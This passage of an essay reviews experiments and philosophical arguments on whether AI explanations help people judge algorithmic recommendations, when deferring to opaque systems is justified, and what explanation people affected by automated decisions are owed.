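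On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the most influential words were highlighted too. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people with explanations did about 5 points better when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

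Bansal and colleagues also tried highlights chosen by a person, and these did no better. For the law-school questions, one of the researchers wrote a sensible-sounding argument for every option, right or wrong, so participants could not count on finding an obvious flaw in the argument for a wrong answer.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations failed in such experiments because using them took about as much effort as doing the task. Reading an argument about a law-school question, for instance, is nearly as much work as answering the question. Under the checking rule, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough.

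They tested this with mazes of three sizes. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong exits with the highlighted route as without it. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, the route made people accept fewer wrong exits and get more mazes right. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too.

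The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong exits as they did with no explanation. In another version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the review ends by calling the film terrible. On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer.

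Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true without explanations. This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known, and some cases could arguably have gone the other way. For example, they count written reasons as allowing verification for quiz questions but not for law-school questions.

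Neither account is enough by itself. The written directions gave the AI's whole route, so a patient person could have used them to verify the exit, but people didn't. Highlighted words in a beer review are quick to read, but they don't settle whether the review is positive. An explanation apparently has to be both quick to use and close to conclusive. Fok and Weld accept much of this, since they treat verification as a matter of degree and think an explanation can help by making verification easier.

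The two accounts are better at explaining why explanations fail to help than why they sometimes do harm. If an explanation doesn't help people check a recommendation, they could ignore it and do as well as they would have without it. In the apartment experiments, the explanations seem to have distracted people. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, they probably made the AI's answer seem more likely to be right than it was.

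The mazes were also an unusually favourable test, because every mistake the AI made could be seen. In real decisions, a program can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, and nobody can verify today whether a defendant will miss court next month. A program may also reach a correct answer for a bad reason. Someone who notices the bad reason may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to work the case out herself and saves no time.

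Some algorithms' positive findings are easier to check than their negative ones. When the embolism program described earlier puts a heat map over a suspected clot, a radiologist can look at that spot and judge for herself. When the program finds no clot, she has to search the whole scan to check the result.

### An opaque algorithm at Tapestry

Explanations don't always make people more likely to follow a recommendation. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment by Kate Kellogg and colleagues at Tapestry, a New York company that owns several fashion brands. Employees called product allocators decide how many of each item to send to each store. They received some recommendations from an algorithm whose workings they could examine and others from a machine learning model they could not interpret. The allocators were more willing to follow the machine learning model.

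The researchers give two reasons. Allocators who could examine the first algorithm tried to troubleshoot it, which sometimes led them to overrule it. Allocators also knew that colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, which made them more willing to accept its recommendations. This second reason is about trust in the people behind a program, not about explanation, and a company could presumably have its staff test a readable algorithm too.

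Explanations are supposed to let people troubleshoot a recommendation, so whether troubleshooting does harm depends on how often the allocators' objections were right. In the demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, people made better forecasts once they knew which features an algorithm used, because they knew something it had left out. An allocator who wrongly believes the algorithm has missed something will make the recommendation worse by adjusting it.

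The allocators' reaction also differs from the experiments with reviews and law-school questions, where explanations made people more likely to agree, perhaps because those explanations supported a particular answer, while the allocators could see a method and find fault with it. The allocators were also experienced in the work, while most participants in the other experiments were members of the public with no special knowledge of the task.

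### Explanations written by language models

Language models can give fluent reasons for almost any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a certain level or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o predicted the same outcomes and was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only its prediction, while the others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations did not significantly affect participants' accuracy, even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right. People who read explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The more persuasive explanations also seemed to make people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones,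 but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

Two other experiments had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer first and then its explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after reading the explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If that was also true of these questions, people were rejecting a lot of good advice, and the explanations didn't change that.

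The explanations that Marusich and colleagues used were all about the same length, so their experiment doesn't show whether longer ones are more convincing. In a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, people who read a language model's explanations overestimated its accuracy. They overestimated it less when the wording of the explanations reflected how confident the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers any better.

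People who know little about AI may be the easiest to mislead. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI wrongly contradicted a person's first choice. After reading a text explanation, people without experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. But experience did not protect people from every type of explanation, since bar charts misled the experienced group 59.0% of the time. Wang (2026), in *Is explanation the cure?*, found that explanations of a news recommender improved understanding mainly among people who already knew more about AI and viewed it more positively. Wang did not test whether they could spot a bad recommendation.

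People who understand an AI better can still rely on it too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who had explanations over-relied on the AI, partly because they understood it better and trusted it more. Riedl and Weidmann's more encouraging results came from people who discussed the problem itself with a model.

Reviews of many studies give little reason to think these experiments are unusual. As mentioned earlier, explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and they did not make dermatologists more accurate. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on examples or on important features among the methods with no effect on appropriate reliance, though 20 of their 22 studies used novices. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) combines 90 studies, but it is about trust, which can rise without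 people making better decisions.

### Showing uncertainty

A simpler approach is to show how likely the recommendation is to be right. Someone who sees "95% sure" can accept it and save her effort for cases marked "60% sure". In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people in the comparison group had this information, and on all three tasks they did better than the AI alone or people alone. But no group saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so we can't tell how much showing the confidence helped.

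Other evidence is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which information about uncertainty improved people's decisions more than a prediction alone did. Raees and Papangelis include displays of uncertainty among the methods that had no effect. Confidence scores also have to be accurate to be useful, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores because they did not match how often it was right. Even accurate scores don't show which 5% of the answers marked "95% sure" are wrong.

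Bansal and colleagues also tried matching explanations to the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, people saw reasons only for the AI's answer, and when it was low, they also saw reasons for its second choice. They agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not improve. To benefit from knowing that a recommendation is doubtful, people must be able to find a better answer themselves.

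### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, disagrees with the usual approach, in which a program gives an answer and then explains why it is correct. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes that a program should help people test their own hypotheses by giving evidence for and against each option, without necessarily recommending one. Miller calls this *evaluative AI*. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with the usual approach, "recommend and defend".

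Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a formula that Good, the statistician mentioned earlier, had helped to develop. The weight that a fact *x* gives to a hypothesis *h* is

weight of evidence = log [ *P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*) ]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is positive if the fact supports the hypothesis and negative if it counts against it, and the program adds up the weights of all the facts. If good construction is four times as common among expensive houses as among others, and a recent building date is three times as common, adding their weights is the same as multiplying the odds that a house is expensive by 12. The method assumes that the facts are independent. New houses may also tend to be well built, in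 which case 12 is too high and the result reflects the same correlation neglect that researchers have found in people.

One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | The same evidence, no recommendation | Evidence about all three prices |
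|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave that their answer was right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. People with evidence about all three prices had the best score and took no longer than the others. Their discrimination (*d*′, calculated as before) was about 0.6, compared with 0.3 for people who saw recommendations. They were better at telling when the model was right and less inclined to agree with it. People who saw evidence for one unnamed option often ignored it, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it referred to.

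The benefit of evidence depended on how often the model was wrong. Le and colleagues had chosen the 12 houses so that it was wrong about half of them. When the model was right, people gave about 7 fewer right answers per hundred with evidence about all three prices than with recommendations. When it was wrong, they gave at most 21 more per hundred with evidence, since a person who rejects the model's wrong price may choose the other wrong one. If people behaved the same way with a better model, they would get more answers right with recommendations once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. Evidence can also mislead people as badly as a recommendation. For one expensive house, the evidence strongly favored a medium price, and all the participants chose medium.

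In a later experiment, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some had no help, some saw recommendations, with or without an explanation, from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. All the groups were about equally accurate, but recommendations made people more willing to say that the theme was present, especially when they included an explanation. People who explored evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence to say so as people who had no help.

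Benk and Miller call this change a hidden bias, and in a criminal investigation it could mean more false accusations. However, people working alone were strongly inclined to say that a theme was absent, so some of them may have been too cautious. Whether a lower threshold is a mistake depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. People who explored the evidence also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be the best approach for some purposes, such as making very large numbers of decisions.

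## Can it be reasonable to follow a recommendation one cannot understand?

Since explanations seldom help people spot a bad recommendation, a doctor may have to decide whether to follow a program's recommendation without understanding how the program works. Some philosophers think she would have no good reason to believe it. Others reply that she needs evidence of how often the program is right, not of how it works. This reply is convincing when somebody has tested the program on cases like hers, but much less so when nobody can check its answers, as with most advice about how to live.

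### Opacity and justification

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity in 2009. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. The same process can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another, as the bank's points score was opaque to the loan applicant but not to the bank. A large neural network is opaque even to its developers. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) lists three sources of opacity: secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of the program. Disclosure can address the first and training the second, but the third remains because nobody can follow billions of calculations.

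Humphreys compared computer processes with mathematical proofs. A mathematician who checks a proof line by line is justified in believing the theorem because she has seen that each step holds. A doctor cannot check a neural network's diagnosis this way. If checking the steps is the only way to justify believing the diagnosis, she is not justified in believing it and should not treat a patient on the basis of it.

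The weak point in this argument is the assumption that her reasons must come from knowing how the process works. People trust their memories without knowing how memory works. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors also use MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain, and we still hold them responsible for the results.

### Computational reliabilism

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result *computational reliabilism*. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medicine. In their example, a program calculates doses of chemotherapy, and medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, even if nobody can trace how the program calculated it.

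Staff still need a way to know whether the program is reliable. Durán and Formanek named four indicators of reliability, shown here with invented examples for the dose program.

| Indicator | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with real data | Its doses match those that worked for earlier patients |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether a result is an accident of how the model was built | Small changes to the model leave the dose about the same |
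| History of successes and failures | Looking at how the same methods have done before | Similar programs have worked in other hospitals |
| Expert knowledge | Asking people who know the field | Cancer specialists have assessed its advice |

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) reorganises and extends the list under three headings: technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into the program, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. Durán includes the second because good test results can mislead. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán argues that the score gives us no reason to believe anyone is a criminal, because the program contained no account of what crime is or why people commit it.

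A strict reliabilist might answer that if the network were right about new faces, its outputs would be worth believing. But a good score on one set of photographs may not carry over to another. No link between faces and crime is known (a case of Sullivan's link uncertainty), so there is little reason to expect that it will.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency alone cannot justify following a recommendation, though they accept it as one more indicator of reliability. A heat map comes from a second program, so the doctor needs a reason to believe that it describes the first one correctly. This is a good argument against post hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a points score that anyone can read.

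### When a good record does not cover the case

A success rate is an average over some group of cases, and it may be a poor guide to the case at hand. Suppose the police compare a picture of a burglar with a million faces, one of which is the burglar's. If their program wrongly matches only one innocent person in 10,000, it is right about 99.99% of the faces. But it will match about 100 innocent people as well as the burglar, so any particular match has about a 1% chance of being right. A detective who believes a match because the program is 99.99% accurate is using the success rate for all faces instead of the rate for matches. Epistemologists use the term *generality problem* for the difficulty of saying which process has to be reliable.

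A program's track record can also go out of date. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a face-recognition program that worked well until the pandemic, when people began to wear masks. The Ariane 5 rocket used guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but it flew differently, and one of its speed readings was too large for the software to store. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

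Durán answers that reliability is conditional, so when circumstances change, we should suspend our confidence in the program until the old conditions return or somebody adapts it. This advice is sensible, but it only helps people who notice the change. A doctor may not know that her hospital's new scanner produces slightly different images, and the program's output will look the same as ever.

Sometimes an algorithm errs even though nothing has changed, because its developers overlooked a kind of case. NarxCare, an American program that looks for misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' medicines were listed under her name. Durán thinks doctors and other experts have to catch such errors, for example by checking a patient's history before they act on a serious accusation. He admits this is a partial return to relying on human judgement. It also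 makes computational reliabilism less convenient than it first seemed, because somebody has to look at individual cases.

Humphreys also objected that a single error can be so serious that we should stop calling a program reliable, however rare such errors are. Durán replies that the error may have been bad luck, and suggests running the program again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is systematic and needs a different remedy. This test will rarely help with image classifiers, which normally give the same output for the same image, whatever caused the mistake. Durán's stronger reply is that every method makes mistakes, so nobody could rely on any method if one bad mistake were always enough to condemn it.

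### What the user knows

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but think it assesses the wrong process. A doctor's belief comes from both the program and her interpretation of its output, so both have to be reliable. Their example is a robot that labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a justified belief in one person and an unjustified one in another.

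They apply this to a robot being developed to help emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. It maps radiation but is currently designed to detect it only from solid objects. A police officer who does not know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory because the map looked clear, even if the robot had worked as designed.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a process must be more reliable when more is at stake. Philosophers illustrate this with a man who believes his bank opens on Saturdays, because it usually does. If depositing a cheque late would only mean a small fine, we may say he knows the bank will be open. If being wrong would be disastrous, we expect him to check. Some philosophers object that the stakes affect what he should do, not what he knows. On either view, someone deciding whether to follow a recommendation should ask for better evidence when a mistake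 would be worse.

Most users have no access to the validation studies and could not judge them anyway. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to test both the program and the people who use it. The certifiers would need a list of the main design choices, the problems the developers foresaw and what they did about them, so reliabilism still requires transparency, but to a specialist rather than to the user. The user then has to trust the certifier, which Schmidt and Blatt think is usually reasonable in liberal democracies, where the public can criticise such institutions.

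### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A doctor who relies on a certificate is taking other people's word for something. Philosophers disagree about what she should then do with her own reasons, and the dispute applies to algorithms too.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's instructions replace a person's own reasons for acting. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) applies this idea, called *preemption*, to belief. If I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing you than by working it out myself, your belief should replace my other reasons and not just be added to them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law.

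Raz's main argument is about track records. Suppose a doctor gives the right yes-or-no answer for 80 patients in 100 and a program for 90, and their errors are independent. They agree about 74 patients and are right about 72 of them. They disagree about the other 26, and the program is right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
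|---|---|
| Keeps her own answer | 80 |
| Switches in half the cases, chosen at random | 85 |
| Always follows the program | 90 |
| Overrides it only in five cases where she knows something decisive | 95 |

If she only gives the program's answer extra weight, she will still overrule it sometimes, and she will usually be wrong when she does. Raz concludes that she can match the program only by always following its answer. Zagzebski also cites an experiment in which a light is green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green about 75% of the time and are right only 62.5% of the time.

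Preemption also protects people from their own biases. Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who points out that someone who worries her judgement is biased cannot fix this by thinking more about the advice, because she would be thinking with the same bias.

Lackey nevertheless rejects preemption and defends the *total evidence* view, on which an expert's word is one more piece of evidence. She objects that preemption would make a cult member's beliefs rational, since someone raised in a cult may conscientiously judge that its leaders know best. She also objects that it leaves no way to reject an outrageous claim. If a churchgoer regards her pastor as a moral authority and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, all her evidence to the contrary stops counting. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey adds the case of an expert who uses his authority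 to abuse people, such as a doctor who assures a patient that an assault is a normal examination.

Defenders of preemption have responded by narrowing it. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel describes a version by Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann that applies only to evidence within the expert's field, and only if the layperson has no reason to think the expert has overlooked it. Hexsel argues that this version doesn't require the patient to believe the abusive doctor, because she has good reason to think he is lying about what he believes. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann accepts that a layperson cannot reject a claim merely because it is outrageous, and defends this because some outrageous claims are true.

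The argument for the narrower version is that if I give my own evidence any weight, my probability will differ from the expert's, which I have reason to think is more accurate. Lackey suggests following the expert unless one is sure that the expert is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople are often sure but mistaken, sometimes because they know so little.

With these exceptions, a doctor who follows preemption can override the program in the five cases where she knows something decisive, but her confidence will still be wrong. The program is right about 97% of the time when she agrees with it (72 of 74) and only about 69% of the time when she disagrees (18 of 26). If she let its answer replace her own reading, she would be 90% sure in both situations. She might make the same decisions if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, but she would not know which patients needed another test. Her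 reading is informative even though the program has already analysed the same scan, because two readers can make different mistakes with the same evidence.

The total evidence view therefore better describes an ideal reasoner, who would update on the program's answer along with all the other evidence. Preemption can still be the better rule for people who weigh evidence badly, as participants in many of the experiments did.

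### Deferring to AI

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that preemption, or setting aside one's own reasons in favor of an expert's verdict, is even riskier with AI than with human experts. Users may assume that an accurate system has already taken their reasons into account. They also see no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake, though this is less true of programs that report how confident they are. And if the system gives no reasons, a doctor who sets hers aside has only the verdict to go on.

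Lange would have people defer to an AI system with a well-established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the area for which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the system probably did not consider.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, but a user who finds none of the four conditions simply defers, so in practice it is close to Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption. An advantage of Lange's view is that it specifies what to look for. A hospital can investigate bias and validation in advance, but only the doctor can tell whether she knows something the program missed, and to do that she needs to know what information it uses.

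Lange also expects the rule to preserve experts' skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions, but nobody has tested this. He thinks few current systems would qualify for deference, though some narrow medical imaging programs come close.

### Authority, expert, witness or instrument

Whether an algorithm can be an authority depends on how "authority" is defined. Goldman's account requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, so present systems probably don't qualify. Lange prefers accounts that only require an authority to be in a much better position to help someone find the truth, and cites Rico Hauswald's argument that some AI systems meet this standard. Zagzebski goes further and, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. If the definition is that broad, calling a program an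 authority means little more than calling it reliable.

Expertise seems to require more. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that an expert must understand her subject and have intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They think a person who has properly made an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. This fits Schmidt and Blatt's point that the person's interpretation is part of the process. But complementarity is uncommon, so a hybrid's results would have to show that it deserves to be treated as an authority.

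Boisseau (2026) argued against comparing AI with human experts at all. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a new case of something that is both a scientific instrument and an expert.

A language model also resembles a witness, since it makes statements and answers questions about them. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, models AI systems as testifiers because they play a similar role to human testifiers in some situations. But a human witness vouches for what she says, and we can blame her if she lied. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sees a related problem in research. Opaque AI does not fit the accepted account of scientific knowledge,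 which relies on networks of trust.

Calling a program an instrument makes little difference to a radiologist deciding whether to follow its recommendation. The label matters more after a mistake, because nobody blames an instrument, so the radiologist or the program's developers will have to answer for the error.

### Advice with no answer to check

People can agree that a prediction is reliable and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could believe the warning and say they were putting safety first. If the program had recommended antibiotics, its record of predicting infections would not have been enough to justify following that recommendation.

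With many questions that people put to language models, there is no record to consult. Nobody can find out how a person's life would have gone if she had taken the other job. Of the four indicators of reliability, validation is then unavailable, but it is still possible to test for robustness. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, have turned this into a method for choices between two options. They define *warrant* as the range of circumstances in which a recommendation has support, and estimate it by checking whether the model changes its mind. For a woman choosing between two jobs, the tests might look like this:

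| Test | Example | Rating if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask again in the same words | No warrant |
| Change something irrelevant | List the jobs in the opposite order | No warrant |
| Add details | She has young children | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift the situation | A similar choice in another industry | Basic warrant |

The recommendation gets the lowest rating that applies, and one that passes every test has strong warrant. Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions about 22 topics. For all seven models, people tended to agree with one another more about the choice when the rating was higher, and this trend was significant for six. Vardi and Sedoc also used 40 questions for which experts had set or confirmed the right category beforehand. In each of six models, the average rating never fell as the experts' category rose, and the upward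 trend was significant in five.

These tests expose bad advice better than they identify good advice. If a model recommends whichever job comes first in the list, its recommendation is worthless. But a model that always recommended the higher-paying job could pass every test and still give bad advice to someone who would hate the work. The two models in the pension experiment treated risk differently, though each could have been perfectly consistent. Agreement among people doesn't prove that advice is good either, since people can share a prejudice.

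### Moral advice

Moral questions are harder still, because we have no independent way to check who gets them right. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that we usually need such a check to identify an expert. For example, we can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather. Without a similar check for morality, computational reliabilism is hard to apply. Developers can measure how often a model agrees with people's moral judgements, but that is evidence of reliability only if those people are right.

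Some philosophers think that deferring on moral questions would be a mistake even if we could identify the experts. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that we should aim to understand why an act is right or wrong, not just know that it is. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for cheating on expenses, and follows its advice without knowing the reasons. He may do the right thing, but he could not explain his decision to the colleague or tell whether the same answer would hold for a smaller sum. This objection is weaker for a medical diagnosis, where a patient mainly wants the right treatment.

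Sliwa disagrees, and thinks moral advice is useful because it can end deliberation. If the man stands to get the colleague's job, he has good reason not to trust his own conclusion. A chatbot would not gain from the promotion. But language models can be biased too, and Vardi and Sedoc cite several studies that found biases related to people's demographic characteristics.

Lackey instead proposes treating experts as advisers, not authorities. This suits moral questions, because people often agree about which considerations matter even when they disagree about the verdict. Lackey's example is abortion, where most people accept that the mother's rights and the fetus's status are both relevant. A chatbot could tell the man about considerations he had missed, such as whether the colleague has been warned before, and he could judge for himself how much they matter. He would then be acting on reasons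 he understood and would not need to know whether the chatbot was reliable about morality. He would still have to tell a good argument from a merely fluent one, which people found difficult with the law-school questions.

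## What explanation is owed to the person the decision affects?

The loan officer had good reason to refuse the woman with 14 points, because the prediction was accurate and the bank could expect to lose money by lending to people with her score. Yet she would probably have repaid. She doesn't know whether the bank had her figures right, what she could do differently next time, or whether anyone considered that she missed the payment because she was in hospital.

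Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* separates substantive fairness, which includes accuracy and non-discrimination, from procedural fairness, which includes transparency, due process and human oversight. Her complaint is mainly about procedure. Philosophers disagree about whether such a complaint gives her a right to an explanation. European law gives her that right in some cases, depending partly on how heavily the bank relied on the score.

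### Planning, contesting and having a say

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares people who face opaque algorithms with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. One of her real cases is from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a complicated, secret model to identify weak teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores and could not find anyone to explain why.

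Vredenburgh thinks these teachers lacked *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them under the rules. It has three parts, and each calls for somewhat different information. For the loan applicant, they might look like this:

| What she wants to do | What she needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Have a say in the rule | The rule and the main reasons for it | Missed payments cost points because the bank thinks they predict default |
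| Correct a mistake or unfair treatment | The rule and why it applies to her | The bank has a record of one missed payment |
| Plan ahead | The rule and what generally makes people more likely to repay | Paying off debt leaves more money for a bad month |

Explanation matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as courts and welfare offices. Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect an important interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and do so without imposing intolerable burdens.

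One alternative to explaining a decision is to give people evidence of unfairness. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer. They might learn their score but not what the employer took it to show, so they would not know whether they had grounds to complain.

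To keep costs down, Vredenburgh asks for general rules and the reasons for them, not an account of every calculation, and wants people to have free expert help. An Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments shows how much people can learn from a general rule. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in six months, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other six. The program would calculate that she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 without work, and could send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing the details of the calculation in their own case.

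That worked because the mistake was in the rule. If a clerk had typed in the wrong income, the worker would also have needed to see the figures the office used. A simplified rule can also be false about a particular person. For example, LIME's account of the loan network was wrong about the applicant's income. Vredenburgh accepts somewhat inaccurate rules for some decisions that distribute benefits. But when a high-stakes decision harms people or concerns something they are entitled to, Vredenburgh would forbid an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to comply.

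### What the decision-maker has to consider

On another view, the bank may have wronged the applicant even if she would never use an explanation. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe people *duties of consideration*, and that using automated systems sometimes violates them. Some of these duties are about evidence. Besides accuracy, the paper discusses decision-makers who ignore available evidence or use morally inadmissible evidence. Other duties are practical and concern how someone gets from the evidence to a decision.

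Suppose the applicant sends the bank a letter from the hospital. With the points score, the officer can see that every missed payment deducts 10 points whatever the reason, and can decide whether the letter should make a difference. With an opaque network, she doesn't know whether the prediction is already adjusted for the illness, or whether it relies on the applicant's address as a proxy for ethnicity. She therefore cannot be sure that the applicant has had proper consideration, even if the network predicts better than she does. *Owning Decisions* describes a related argument by Reuben Binns, that only human judgement can do justice to the particulars of each case.

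The two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same refusal. An officer could explain the rule perfectly and offer an appeal, but still fail in her duty of consideration by ignoring the letter. When a screening program flags a family, a young child in that family cannot plan around the program's rules or contest them, but child protection staff still owe the child consideration. The duty also gives the officer a reason to understand the program herself, whether or not the applicant asks about it.

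It is harder to say how much consideration of a person's circumstances is enough. No bank can investigate everything about every applicant, and a fixed rule at least treats their missed payments alike. Considering individual circumstances can also make decisions less accurate, as it seems to have done for most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm. Anyone who defends the duty to consider them has to say when a person may insist on it even though accuracy may suffer.

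### Human opacity, gaming and accuracy

People often cannot explain their own decisions either. A loan officer may refuse someone on a hunch and think of a respectable reason afterwards. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard.

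*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* replies that human decisions are easier to understand than an AI's because we know a good deal about the social norms that shape them. We also don't need the decision-maker to give us an explanation if we can find it ourselves. But the explanation we find has to be correct, and a familiar norm can make a false one sound plausible. A better reply is that Vredenburgh holds people to the same standard. A bureaucracy that hides its rules, like the one in *The Trial*, violates the right to an explanation even though it uses no computers. The objection is therefore a reason to demand more of officials, and it doesn't justify lowering the standard for algorithms.

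Explanations can also help people game the system. If the loan applicant pays off £2,000 of her debt from her savings to reach 20 points, she may become a safer borrower. If she borrows the £2,000 from her brother and doesn't mention it, she gets the same points but is no more likely to repay. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what causes borrowers to repay, so that they change that and not just the figures on the form. But the right to an explanation also covers the bank's rule, so this reduces the problem without removing it.

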